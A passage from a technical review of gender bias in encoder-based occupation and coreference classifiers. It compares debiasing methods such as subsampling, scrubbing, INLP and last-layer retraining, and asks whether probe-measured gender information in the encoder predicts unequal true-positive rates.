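(λ − ½) · w · (z₁ − z₂)

The penalty is small only if w gives little weight to the differences between women and men with the same label. The penalty also discourages the layer from using differences unrelated to gender among people with the same label, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

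Du and colleagues tested the method on three binary tasks. The first uses Adult, a census dataset, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. The second uses MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, to predict whether a person uses a lot of medical care, with white and non-white people as the groups. The third uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, to recognise wavy hair, again with gender as the protected attribute.

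The table uses two measures. The parity ratio divides the rate of favourable predictions in the disadvantaged group by the rate in the other group, so 1 is ideal. The odds difference adds the gap in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates, so 0 is ideal, although gaps in opposite directions can also cancel to give 0.

| Dataset | Layers retrained | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Odds difference |
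|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | None | 86.2% | 0.866 | −0.210 |
| MEPS | Last two | 83.9% | 0.964 | −0.099 |
| MEPS | Last only | 83.7% | 0.971 | −0.076 |
| CelebA | Last two | 66.8% | 0.836 | −0.290 |
| CelebA | Last only | 64.1% | 0.966 | −0.052 |
| Adult | Last two | 81.4% | 0.923 | −0.049 |

On MEPS, the method roughly halved the odds difference and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Another table in the paper lists the same model's parity ratio as 0.936 instead of 0.964, probably because two digits were swapped. On both datasets where Du and colleagues compared them, retraining only the last layer produced fairer results than retraining the last two layers, but it lost another 2.7 points of accuracy on CelebA.

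The evidence for Adult is less complete because Du and colleagues show the ordinary model's results only as a point on a graph. They also label the table of Adult results "MEPS", although they attribute its figures to Adult in the text and the accuracy doesn't match their other MEPS results. In a separate analysis of Adult, they trained one linear classifier to predict gender from the representations and another to imitate the top layers. The cosine similarity between the weights for "male" and those for "high income" fell from 0.272 to 0.075, so the retrained layers relied much less on the direction that identifies men.

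Welfert and colleagues analysed a closely related method that mixes the vectors in random proportions instead of always averaging them. They modelled each group's vectors as normally distributed with the same spread, and assumed among other things that the difference between classes is unrelated to the difference between groups. Under these assumptions, the lowest possible error in the worst-off group is the same for mixing, subsampling and reweighting. On the hair-colour task, mixing had a worst-group error of 22.9%, close to the errors of the other two methods.

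Du and colleagues did not test their method on occupations or with a pretrained language model. For Adult and MEPS, their encoder was a single layer of 50 units. Applying the method to Bias in Bios would require a different way of finding pairs. They chose each partner from the same batch of training examples, 64 people for Adult and MEPS, and a batch of 64 biographies would rarely contain even one rapper, let alone both a female and a male rapper.

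### Training without gender labels

Most of these methods require the gender of everyone in the training data, which a developer may not have or may not be allowed to use. Hill and colleagues' experiments suggest that a method without these labels still has to make the data more balanced. They retrained last layers on data in which the smaller groups were 5% to 100% the size of the larger ones, and found significant gains only when this data was better balanced than the original training data. One existing method without group labels, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to examples for which the original model assigned a low probability to the correct label. Hill and colleagues argue that it works because many of these examples belong to the smaller groups, so the weights partly balance the data.

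Du and colleagues use a similar idea to guess the labels. They train a second model with a loss that exaggerates bias:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Compared with ordinary training, this loss multiplies an example's influence by p^q, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With q = 0.6, the value used for MEPS, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 94% of its influence, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 25%. Training therefore gives more weight to people the model already classifies easily, who tend to fit the existing correlation. Among people with the favourable label, Du and colleagues assign those with confident predictions to the advantaged group and the rest to the disadvantaged group. For the unfavourable label, they do the reverse.

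The table's results for their method all use these guessed labels. Using real labels instead improved the fairness results by about 10% on average. But Du and colleagues also found that random labels reduced the odds difference on MEPS from −0.210 to −0.163, about 40% of the improvement they got from the guesses. They explain that some random pairs still combine people from different groups. The penalty and the softer training targets may also reduce differences between groups regardless of who is paired with whom. The guesses are also likely to be noisy, since among high-income people in Adult, the average predicted probability of a high income was only 0.078 higher for men than for women.

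Romanov and colleagues used people's names instead. They represented each name by averaging the word vectors for the first and last names, which reflect associations with gender and race. They added one of two penalties to the training loss. For the first, they grouped the names into 12 clusters and penalised differences between clusters in the average probability the classifier gave to people's correct occupations. The second penalised the covariance between each person's name vector and the probability given to their correct occupation. They used the names only to calculate the loss during training, so the finished classifier doesn't need them.

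Their classifier is a single layer applied directly to a record of which words occur in a biography, so it is a useful test of what a classification layer can do alone. On Bias in Bios, the better version of the name penalty reduced the RMS gap from 0.173 to 0.165, while the average true positive rate over occupations fell from 78.8% to 78.1%. Scrubbing reduced the gap much more, to 0.111, and adding the name penalty lowered it only to 0.107.

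Romanov and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to overfitting. For each occupation, the layer had weights for more than 11,000 words. With the stronger cluster penalty, the gap between women and men was only 0.05 on the training data, but this didn't carry over to new biographies. A layer on 768-dimensional BERT vectors has far fewer weights, so the penalty might generalise better there.

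On Adult, the covariance penalty reduced the gap from 0.299 to 0.163 and lowered the average true positive rate by only half a point. The dataset contains no names, so Romanov and colleagues assigned each person a name drawn to match their recorded gender and race. These names may be more reliable signs of gender than real ones, which makes the result weaker evidence for training without gender labels than it seems.

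*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) trains a second classifier to predict whether the main model will classify each biography correctly. It gives less weight to biographies for which this is easy to predict, on the assumption that the main model is relying on a shortcut. It also fine-tunes the encoder, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of changing the classification layer. With BERT, the correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women fell from 0.809 to 0.694, but the RMS gap barely changed, from 0.136 to 0.137, and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.6%. A version that used gender labels to choose the weights reduced the correlation to 0.602 and the RMS gap to 0.122, with an accuracy of 83.4%.

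## The position that both parts contribute, and the test of retraining on the original data

Retraining the classification layer on balanced data removed about half of the TPR gap without changing the encoder, so how a developer trains that layer clearly matters. Orgad and colleagues still conclude that bias comes partly from the language model and partly from the classifier, and they advise developers to work on both. Their main evidence about the encoder comes from a test in which they debias a whole model, discard its classification layer, train a new one, and check whether the bias returns.

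### How the test works

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa and a classification layer together on debiased biographies.
2. Measure the TPR gaps and the gender extractability (compression).
3. Freeze the encoder and discard the classification layer.
4. Train a new linear layer on the original biographies, with their unbalanced gender mix.
5. Measure the TPR gaps again.

If fine-tuning on debiased data has removed gender from the representations, a new classification layer trained on the original data cannot learn to use it, and the gaps should stay small. The gaps should return if fine-tuning has mainly changed the classification layer. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned ten models with each debiasing method and trained ten new layers on each encoder. As a control, they did the same with models fine-tuned on the original data.

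| Data used for fine-tuning | Compression | TPR gap sum, before | TPR gap sum, after | Correlation with share of women, before | Correlation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 2.391 | 2.482 | 0.763 | 0.777 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 1.598 | 2.164 | 0.319 | 0.704 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 2.145 | 2.593 | 0.729 | 0.813 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 2.019 | 1.989 | 0.704 | 0.714 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main table has different "after" values for some other measures, such as a sufficiency of 1.32 for the subsampled model, where the appendix has 8.370. The appendix values are more plausible because one of the conflicting values in the main table, 2.56, matches a standard deviation in the appendix.

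### How much of the bias returned

The control shows what a new layer does when nobody has debiased the encoder. For subsampling, the share of the bias that returned is therefore

(2.164 − 1.598) / (2.482 − 1.598) = 0.566 / 0.884 = 64%

The average gap per occupation rose from 5.7 points to 7.7, compared with 8.9 in the control. Measured by the correlation with the share of women, 84% of the bias returned. The precision gaps that Orgad and colleagues report rose from 1.549 to 3.555, which is 93% of the way back to the control. The false positive gaps ended slightly above the control, at 0.081 compared with 0.073.

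The TPR gaps returned only partly. After retraining, their sum was still 13% below the control's, although both classification layers were trained on the same unbalanced biographies. The ten layers trained on the same encoder are not independent, but the difference is more than twice its standard error even if each encoder counts only once. Subsampling therefore seems to have made a lasting change to the encoder.

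It is less clear what that change was. The compression of 3.57 is a little lower than the control's 4.12, but the values varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.2) that the difference may be due to chance. One untested possibility is that the subsampled encoder learned to represent the occupations of women in male-dominated fields more clearly, which would narrow the gaps without hiding anyone's gender.

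With scrubbing, the bias did not return at all. The encoder had learned to predict occupations from texts without pronouns, so keeping information about pronouns in the vector it passed to the classification layer would have done little to improve its predictions. The vector therefore apparently contained little gender information for the new layer to use, even though that layer was trained on unscrubbed biographies. The low compression fits this explanation, although Orgad and colleagues do not say whether they measured it on scrubbed or unscrubbed biographies. If they used scrubbed ones, the deletions account for some of the low figure.

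This reverses the ranking of the two methods. Subsampling gave the fairer classifier, with a sum of 1.598 compared with 2.019 for scrubbing, but scrubbing's encoder was safer to reuse with unbalanced data.

Oversampling had the worst result after retraining, a sum of 2.593. That is only about one standard error above the control, counting each encoder as one observation. The test therefore does not establish that oversampling left the encoder more biased than ordinary fine-tuning did, even though oversampling doubled the compression.

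### Less bias returned in coreference resolution

Orgad and colleagues ran the same test on coreference resolution, the task of finding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. They trained on OntoNotes, a general collection of annotated text, and tested on WinoBias, a set of sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy," the model has to link "she" to the physician. They measured bias as the difference in F1, a standard score for this task, between sentences that match occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them.

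One debiasing method, counterfactual augmentation, adds a copy of each training example with the genders swapped. It reduced the F1 difference from 6.63 to 2.30. After Orgad and colleagues retrained the final part of the model on the original data, the difference rose to 3.67, compared with 6.07 in the control, so 36% of the bias returned. When they also removed names from the training text, only 12% returned.

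Augmentation had also changed the encoder. Compression fell from 1.98 to 1.50, a clear drop relative to the variation between runs. A likely reason is that augmentation trains the model on pairs of texts that differ only in gender and have the same correct answer, which directly trains the encoder to treat them alike. Subsampling provides no such pairs. The compression values are not comparable with those for biographies, because the probe in this task predicts the stereotypical gender of an occupation word. The two tasks also differ in their data and model design, so the comparison cannot show that augmentation would do better than subsampling on biographies.

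### Whether the debiasing is "superficial"

Orgad and colleagues call debiasing superficial when it makes predictions fairer but leaves gender easy to extract from the representations. They describe the effect of subsampling as "primarily cosmetic". They are concerned because developers reuse encoders. A company might fine-tune an encoder on balanced biographies and later give it to a team building a different classifier. The team might assume the encoder is already debiased and train a new layer on unbalanced data without checking the result.

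They cite *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) as an example of such reuse. Jin and colleagues asked whether the benefits of debiasing carry over to new data and tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset with adversarial training, then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the encoder and new layer on other data without further debiasing.

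In one experiment, both datasets were halves of Bias in Bios. In another, the model learned occupation prediction first and coreference resolution second.

| Training | TPR gap on the second half of Bias in Bios | F1 difference on WinoBias |
|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only | 13.83 | 8.04 |
| Both datasets, no debiasing | 12.59 | 10.54 |
| Both datasets, debiasing on the first | 11.99 | 9.27 |
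| Second dataset only, with debiasing | 9.61 | not tested |

The coreference results support the concern about reusing an encoder. Training on Bias in Bios before the coreference task increased bias in that task by 2.5 points, so an encoder can carry bias from one task to another. Debiasing during the first task removed about half of this increase.

On Bias in Bios, debiasing the first half lowered the gap by 0.6 points more than ordinary training on the same two halves. Debiasing directly on the second half lowered it by 4.2 points. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the 0.6-point difference could be due to chance. Jin and colleagues find more consistent benefits for hate speech and toxicity classifiers and conclude that the effects of debiasing transfer, though they recommend checking each new classifier for bias. Their conclusion is milder than Orgad and colleagues' warning that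 reuse could nullify the debiasing. It also concerns a different method, since adversarial training acts directly on the encoder and subsampling does not.

Many developers now adapt a language model by writing a prompt instead of training a new classification layer. This leaves no separate layer to retrain, so bias inside the language model is harder to avoid. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with 7 to 70 billion weights on WinoBias. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the sentence had a male pronoun than when it had a female one. They did this with the model's ordinary next-word predictions and again with multiple-choice prompts. The two sets of biases had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

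The size of the bias can change even when the correlation is high. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a simple prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues also point out that their correlations do not establish what caused the bias in the prompted answers.

### The case against the label

A recruiter uses a classifier's predictions, so the classifier can harm a candidate through its errors. A probe's ability to predict a female surgeon's gender from an intermediate vector does not harm her if the classifier identifies female and male surgeons equally often. The classification layer's weights are as much a part of the deployed model as the encoder's, and they stay the same unless a developer replaces them.

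The test has another weakness. Its last step trains a classification layer on unbalanced data, so the layer gives weight to gender whenever the representation reveals it. The gaps would therefore return for any encoder that reveals gender, even one that represented the occupations of women and men equally well, so the result mainly shows how unbalanced data affects a classification layer.

Training the new layer on balanced data would be a better test of the encoder's own contribution, because the imbalance could no longer produce a gap. The experiment with frozen RoBERTa is close to this test, and its layer trained on balanced data had TPR gaps about as small as those of the model fine-tuned on balanced data.

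"Superficial" is thus a fair description of subsampling's effect on the encoder, and a useful warning to anyone who plans to reuse it. But it is misleading for the classifier, whose errors did become more equal. The retraining test is important for a developer who publishes only the encoder, while the gaps in the model's predictions matter more for one who deploys the complete model.

### Why the bias does not divide into two shares

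Even if bias comes "in part" from the encoder and "in part" from the classification layer, it cannot be divided into shares such as 40% and 60%, because the effects of the two causes do not add together. The constructed example of nurses and surgeons, in which women's and men's biographies provide equally clear evidence of their occupations, shows why. The table gives the TPR gap for surgeons in that example.

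| | Unbalanced training data | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| Representation reveals gender | −20 points | 0 |
| Representation does not reveal gender | 0 | 0 |

Starting from the top left, hiding gender removes the whole gap, and so does balancing the data. The first result suggests that the encoder is responsible for all 20 points, and the second suggests the same of the classification layer, so the two shares would add up to 200%. Starting from the bottom right, neither revealing gender nor unbalancing the data creates a gap on its own, so both shares would be zero.

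This is an interaction: the effect of one cause depends on whether the other is present. If G is the size of the gap, the causes add up only when

G(both) − G(gender only) − G(imbalance only) + G(neither) = 0

Here the left side is 20. A developer could split the gap by averaging the effect of each fix over the two orders in which the causes could be fixed, as the Shapley value in game theory does. That would assign 10 points to each cause. But the equal split comes from the averaging rule, and a developer who relied on it would wrongly expect fixing one cause to leave half of the gap.

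The RMS gaps that Han and colleagues measured on frozen BERT vectors, in points, provide a real version of the table.

| | Original training data | Subsampled training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT vectors | 16.0 | 9.7 |
| Vectors after INLP | 6.7 | 5.9 |

INLP reduced the gap by 9.3 points with the original data but only 3.8 with the subsampled data. Subsampling reduced it by 6.3 points with the original vectors but only 0.8 after INLP. If the two effects had added up, using both would have left a gap of 0.4 points instead of 5.9. The two methods evidently remove much of the same bias.

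The real table is less clear-cut than the constructed one. INLP leaves some gender information in place and removes some occupation information. The remaining 5.9 points include sampling noise and perhaps differences in how clearly women's and men's biographies indicate their occupations. Those differences are the best candidate for a separate contribution from the encoder or the text.

### When balancing the data has little effect

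An interaction could also help explain why some researchers found no benefit from balancing. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on Bias in Bios and measured the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates for each occupation. Subsampling barely changed the pattern, with a correlation of 0.94 between the results with and without it. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiment with BERT and also found no improvement.

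Both teams used scrubbed biographies, whereas Orgad and colleagues subsampled biographies that still contained names and pronouns. Scrubbing had already removed the clearest signs of gender, so balancing had less to correct. A correlation of 0.94 also does not rule out that all the gaps shrank in proportion.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Baksi and colleagues then deleted the 75 frequent words whose BERT vectors were closest to pronouns such as "he" and "she", and the bias fell in every occupation. So the scrubbed biographies must still have contained words that contributed to the gaps. If those words had mattered only as signs of gender, balancing the data should also have reduced the gaps. They may instead have affected how clearly the biographies indicated an occupation.

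Steed and colleagues also found a different kind of interaction in a classifier that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. Such classifiers often flag harmless comments that contain terms for certain groups, such as "gay". The researchers deleted every comment containing these terms from the fine-tuning data. With pretrained RoBERTa, the pattern of bias across the terms hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern). With a RoBERTa that started from random weights, the original pattern disappeared (a correlation of 0.09). But if even a few of the comments remained in the data, the randomly initialized model learned the same biases as the pretrained one.

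For toxic comments, either pretraining or the fine-tuning data was enough to produce the pattern, so removing it required fixing both. In the constructed example of nurses and surgeons, the gap appeared only when both causes were present, so fixing either one removed it. A developer cannot tell from the gap alone which situation applies.

Some recent methods change both parts for this reason. *SWiFT* (2025) first fine-tunes the encoder to remove bias from its features, then resets and retrains the classification layer, because a layer can combine debiased features in a biased way. Changing only the representations can even reduce accuracy. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compares linear classifiers on UrbanCars, a set of car images in which the background and nearby objects are misleading clues to the type of car. Accuracy in the worst-off group was 38.7%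 with unmodified features from a frozen model, but between 3.2% and 11.3% with features from three debiasing methods. Overall accuracy also fell.

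## Whether gender information in the encoder predicts biased output

Developers remove gender information from encoders because they expect the resulting classifiers to be less biased. If they are right, they could also use a probe to tell which of two models is fairer before measuring a TPR gap. If gender information in the encoder is unrelated to bias in the output, they could spend a lot of effort on the encoder without helping anyone the model classifies. Researchers have tested for a relationship by measuring both in many models, but their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

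### How far a probe can limit the gap

In theory, a probe's accuracy sets an upper limit on the TPR gap. Take an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, and guess each person's gender from the classifier's result alone: "woman" if it got the occupation right and "man" if it got it wrong. The share of correct guesses is

½ · [TPR(women) + 1 − TPR(men)] = ½ · (1 + gap)

If the gap is negative, reversing the guesses gives ½ · (1 + |gap|). The classifier computes its prediction from the representation, so the best possible probe on the representation must do at least this well. If that probe has accuracy A within the occupation, then

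|gap| ≤ 2A − 1

A probe accuracy of 55% limits the gap to 10 points, but 75% allows a gap of up to 50 points, and 98% allows up to 96. The limit is therefore useful only when the probe does little better than chance. At higher accuracies, a method could remove a lot of gender information and leave the gap unchanged, or even increase it. Real probes may also miss information that a better one would find, so the limit calculated from their accuracy can be too low.

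### Eight methods on the same biographies

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared eight training methods on Bias in Bios. They trained a small network on top of frozen BERT vectors and used a neural probe to measure leakage at the network's last hidden layer. Fairness in the table is 100 minus the RMS gap in points, and all figures are averages over five runs.

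| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 82.3 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training, three adversaries | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| FairBatch (adjusts sampling during training) | 82.2 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| EO-GLB (adjusts the weights of groups in the loss) | 81.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |
| Gated model with balanced training | 83.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
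| Contrastive, overall | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, within occupations | 81.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

The two contrastive methods are Shen and colleagues' own. They use the loss

L = L(task) + α · C(occupation) − β · C(gender)

C(occupation) is low when people with the same occupation have more similar vectors than people with different occupations, and C(gender) is defined the same way for gender. The minus sign makes training mix women's and men's vectors together. The overall version does this across the whole batch, and the other version does it separately for each occupation.

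The overall version had the lowest leakage, but its fairness score was slightly lower than standard training's. The gated model, which takes gender as an input, had 100% leakage and one of the highest fairness scores, so a classifier can be fair even if its representation contains gender. Its balanced training did little to reward using gender in a way that favours one group.

The poor result of the contrastive methods is weaker evidence, because Shen and colleagues suspected that these methods struggle with many classes. They tested this on subsets of the data with two to eight occupations. The contrastive methods had one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness with two occupations, and the worst with eight. On tweets, where the task has only two labels, the overall version reduced leakage about race from 87.9% to 54.2% and raised fairness from 61.2 to 88.1. FairBatch reached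 a fairness of 90.6 on the same tweets with a leakage of 88.4%, so removing the information was one way to narrow the gap, but not the only way.

Even the lowest leakage on Bias in Bios was far above the roughly 54% accuracy of always guessing "male". If a leakage of 76.3% also held within each occupation, it would allow TPR gaps of up to 53 points, while the measured RMS gap was about 16 points. The experiment therefore shows only what happens when a method removes some of the gender information rather than nearly all of it.

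### How weak the correlation of −0.222 is

Shen and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.222 between representational fairness (low leakage) and empirical fairness (small gaps) on Bias in Bios, so models with less leakage tended to have slightly larger gaps. For tweets, the correlation was 0.072.

They calculated these figures from simulated points rather than directly from their 40 runs. They sorted the eight methods into five groups, fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to each method's five runs, and drew 20,000 random points from each group. This gave every group equal weight, but the 100,000 simulated points contain no more information than the 40 runs. Runs of the same method also resemble one another, so the effective sample size is closer to eight. With eight independent observations, a correlation of −0.222 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.80 to 0.57, which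 includes a fairly strong relation in either direction.

The figure is also hard to reproduce. With the groups weighted equally, the averages and standard deviations in the results table imply a correlation of about −0.46. The same calculation for tweets gives 0.06, close to the published 0.072, so the method of calculation probably does not explain the difference. Without the two contrastive methods, the correlation on Bias in Bios becomes slightly positive, at about 0.2.

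Shen and colleagues conclude that representational fairness does not imply empirical fairness. The gated model and the overall contrastive method support this well. The correlation adds little support, and it does not show that removing gender information makes a classifier less fair.

### Compression before and after retraining

Orgad and colleagues found a clearer relation between compression and bias when they gave every encoder a new classification layer trained on the same data. They fitted straight lines to predict each measure of bias from an encoder's compression. The table gives each line's R-squared, the share of the variation in bias that compression accounts for. "Before" refers to the complete fine-tuned models, and "after" to the same encoders with a new classification layer trained on the original data.

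| Measure of bias | Occupations, before | Occupations, after | Coreference, before | Coreference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, sum | 0.049 | 0.449 | 0.817 | 0.752 |
| TPR gap, correlation with share of women | 0.046 | 0.304 | 0.222 | 0.006 |
| FPR gap, sum | 0.353 | 0.046 | 0.844 | 0.773 |
| Separation | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.835 | 0.776 |
| Sufficiency | 0.202 | 0.567 | 0.825 | 0.753 |

In occupation prediction, compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in the sum of the TPR gaps before retraining, but 45% afterwards. The classification-layer position predicts this increase. Before retraining, some classification layers had learned from balanced biographies and others from unbalanced ones, so two encoders with similar compression could have very different gaps. Subsampled models, for example, had almost the same compression as ordinary ones but much smaller gaps. After retraining,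 every classification layer had learned from the same unbalanced biographies, and the gaps depended more on how much gender information the encoder supplied.

The evidence for this is only moderate. The retrained models share 40 encoders, and much of the variation in compression comes from differences between the four kinds of training data. A line fitted to these models may mostly reflect that scrubbing lowers both compression and bias while oversampling raises compression. The relation was also weaker when Orgad and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeBERTa, a later language model, where R-squared for the sum of the TPR gaps rose from 0.000 to 0.200.

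The FPR gap showed the opposite pattern. After retraining, the subsampled encoders had the largest FPR gaps despite fairly low compression. The oversampled encoders had smaller gaps than the ordinary ones, even though their compression was the highest. Orgad and colleagues suggest that compression captures only part of the bias in a representation.

They nevertheless recommend compression for comparing models, especially when there is little test data. This can fail for complete classifiers. In their own results, a developer who chose by compression would prefer the scrubbed models to the subsampled ones, although the latter had smaller TPR gaps.

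With RoBERTa, compression at least predicted bias better than the other encoder measure tested, the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). CEAT compares how close male and female names are to words about careers and families in the encoder's vector space. In occupation prediction, CEAT accounted for at most 8% of the variation in any measure of bias with RoBERTa, and at most 15% with DeBERTa.

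### Why the relation is stronger in coreference

For coreference, compression accounted for about 80% of the variation in most measures, even before retraining. One reason is that the probe and the bias score measure nearly the same thing in this task. Orgad and colleagues hid the pronouns and trained the probe to predict the stereotypical gender of an occupation word, such as "female" for "secretary". A model that makes this connection is likely to link "she" to the secretary rather than the physician, which is the error that the test sentences measure. For biographies, the probe instead predicts the gender of the person described, which is not a bias in itself.

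Counterfactual augmentation lowered both compression and bias in coreference, while removing names alone lowered neither. The models therefore form two clusters. Those with augmentation have a compression of about 1.5 and an F1 difference of about 2.4, and those without it have a compression of about 2.0 and a difference of about 7. A straight line fits two separate clusters well even if compression and bias are unrelated within each one, so the R-squared of 0.82 may reflect little more than the effect of augmentation on both quantities. In occupation prediction, by contrast, subsampling reduced the gaps without changing compression much.

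For biographies, compression predicted the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women, but for coreference it hardly did. Orgad and colleagues had taken the shares of women from the training data for biographies and from US labour statistics for coreference. When they used labour statistics for the biographies too, compression no longer predicted the correlation. The relation in the table thus depends on which of these sources the shares come from.

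### Bias from pretraining and bias from the fine-tuning data

Steed and colleagues studied the related "bias transfer hypothesis", which holds that stereotypes a language model learns in pretraining cause biased predictions after fine-tuning. They measured the stereotypes in RoBERTa with sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse". For each occupation, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two pronouns, adjusting for the probabilities it assigned when the occupation was hidden.

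They then altered the model in several ways, fine-tuned each version on scrubbed biographies, and calculated the log ratio of women's to men's true positive rates in each occupation. The table shows how closely each version's pattern across the 28 occupations matched the unaltered model's.

| Change to the model | Correlation of stereotypes with the original | Correlation of TPR ratios with the original |
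|---|---|---|
| Random weights instead of pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian noise added to the word vectors | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise added to the word vectors | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| SentDebias, at its highest setting | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The first and third rows show that stereotypes from pretraining did not determine the errors. A model without pretraining had none of the original pattern of stereotypes, but after fine-tuning it favoured women and men in nearly the same occupations as the original model. Uniform noise preserved most of the stereotypes but changed the errors more than removing pretraining did.

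SentDebias needs more care. It replaces each word vector h with

h − γ · (the part of h that lies in the gender directions)

Setting γ to 1 removes that part. The highest setting, γ = 50, leaves −49 times the original part, which reverses the gender signal and makes it much larger. The correlation of 0.96 shows that fine-tuning can overcome even a reversed and enlarged signal, but it doesn't show the effect of removing gender. Steed and colleagues found that the TPR ratios also stayed roughly constant at lower settings. Male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be classified correctly, the same ratio as for the bag-of-words classifier in 2019.

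To compare the two possible sources of bias, they fitted the regression

log(TPR of women / TPR of men) = β₀ + β₁ · (stereotype score) + β₂ · (share of women in the data) + controls

For unaltered RoBERTa, the stereotype score alone explained 3% of the variation, and adding the share of women raised this to 50%. Across all the pretrained versions, an increase of ten percentage points in the share of women was associated with a 6.5% higher TPR ratio. A decrease of 0.3 in the stereotype score, about as much as debiasing changed it for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio.

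The ranking of the two sources is convincing, but the regression makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Its 140 observations for unaltered RoBERTa combine 28 occupations with five sentence templates, so each TPR ratio appears five times. The share of women may also be a proxy for other differences between occupations, such as how closely women's biographies resemble the typical biography in the field.

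These results do not settle whether the bias comes from the encoder or the classification layer. Fine-tuning changes both, so even an encoder that starts with random weights can learn from the biographies which words indicate gender. The stereotype score also does not measure how easily gender can be extracted from the encoder's vectors. An encoder could rate "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon" as equally plausible and still produce vectors from which a probe easily recovers the pronoun. The results are evidence against removing stereotypes before fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about removing gender information from the encoder afterward.

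### Whether this conflicts with the success of subsampling

Equalising the numbers of women and men in the fine-tuning data reduced bias in one study but not in another. When Steed and colleagues closed the difference in steps from 0% to 100%, bias remained fairly stable. Orgad and colleagues reduced the sum of the TPR gaps by a third when they fine-tuned RoBERTa on subsampled biographies.

The different texts probably explain much of this conflict. Steed and colleagues balanced scrubbed biographies, which left less bias to correct than the unscrubbed ones in the other experiment. In the constructed example of nurses and surgeons, the gap was 20 points when gender was obvious but only two when the classifier had to guess it.

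What remains after scrubbing may come from differences in how women and men describe the same job. Steed and colleagues offer a similar explanation: resampling changes how many biographies of each gender the model sees, but not the context words appear in. The direct test would be to subsample both scrubbed and unscrubbed biographies with the same model and measure, but none of these experiments did this.

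In their 2024 experiments with BERT, Baksi and colleagues found that resampling also changed little and that the share of women again predicted the TPR ratios better than the stereotype score did. They reduced the bias by deleting 75 words associated with gender, then tried a second way of finding such words, scoring each one by its position along a gender direction in Word2vec, an older set of word vectors. Deleting the high-scoring words reduced the bias in the pretrained model by a similar amount, so the result does not depend on one particular list.

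In the version of BERT without pretraining, deleting the associated words left almost no bias in any occupation. More bias remained in the pretrained version, which suggests that pretraining helps a model use weaker signs of gender, or preserves other differences between women's and men's biographies. According to the paper's abstract, even slight changes to how often words and groups occur together have a significant effect on a pretrained model. This claim contradicts the paper's resampling results and seems to refer to the deletion of words.

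### The argument that the two can be independent

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that we should not expect association bias and empirical fairness to be closely related. Association bias refers to systematic differences in how a model represents words for different groups, such as a closer link between "man" and "doctor" than between "woman" and "doctor". Empirical fairness means that the model works equally well for users from each group.

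Their thought experiment has four groups of people, from the north, east, west and south, and a classifier that labels messages as negative, positive or neutral. In a simple version, each message is one word. A quarter of each group's messages are the name of one other group, used as an insult. Southerners, for example, use "northern". The rest are a negative, a positive and a neutral word that all groups share. The classifier learns to label "northern" as negative, which is an association bias against northerners, but it labels every message correctly.

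If a developer removes the association between "northern" and negative messages, the classifier works no better for northerners, because they never write the word. But it may now mislabel a quarter of the messages from southerners, who do. Removing the bias against northerners would then have made the model less fair to southerners.

The harm to southerners depends on whether the classifier falls back on the base rate. Half of all messages in the example are negative, so a classifier that did so would still label "northern" as negative. The main point holds either way, because northerners gain nothing.

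Cabello and colleagues say that the two kinds of bias are linked only if there is an "in-group affinity", meaning that people use the words for their own group more often than others do, or differently. They cite studies in which people talked more about other groups. On Twitter, for example, Democrats mentioned Trump and the Republican party more often than Republicans did.

This argument is weaker for occupation prediction. The words for each group appear mainly in that group's own texts ("she" in women's biographies, "he" in men's), so the classifier's treatment of "she" directly affects its errors on women. The gated model better illustrates independence in this task, because its representation reveals each person's gender and the gaps are still fairly small.

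Cabello and colleagues also compared the two kinds of bias in 13 language models. One of their bias scores measures how much an occupation word changes the relative probability of "he" and "she" in a sentence. They measured fairness by comparing how often a model's guess for a missing word matched women's answers and how often it matched men's. RoBERTa's base version had one of the higher bias scores but almost no fairness gap. Across the 13 models, their published figures give a correlation of about −0.04 between the size of this bias score and the size of the fairness gap. With so few models, a moderate relation in either direction is still possible.

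### Where encoders store gender

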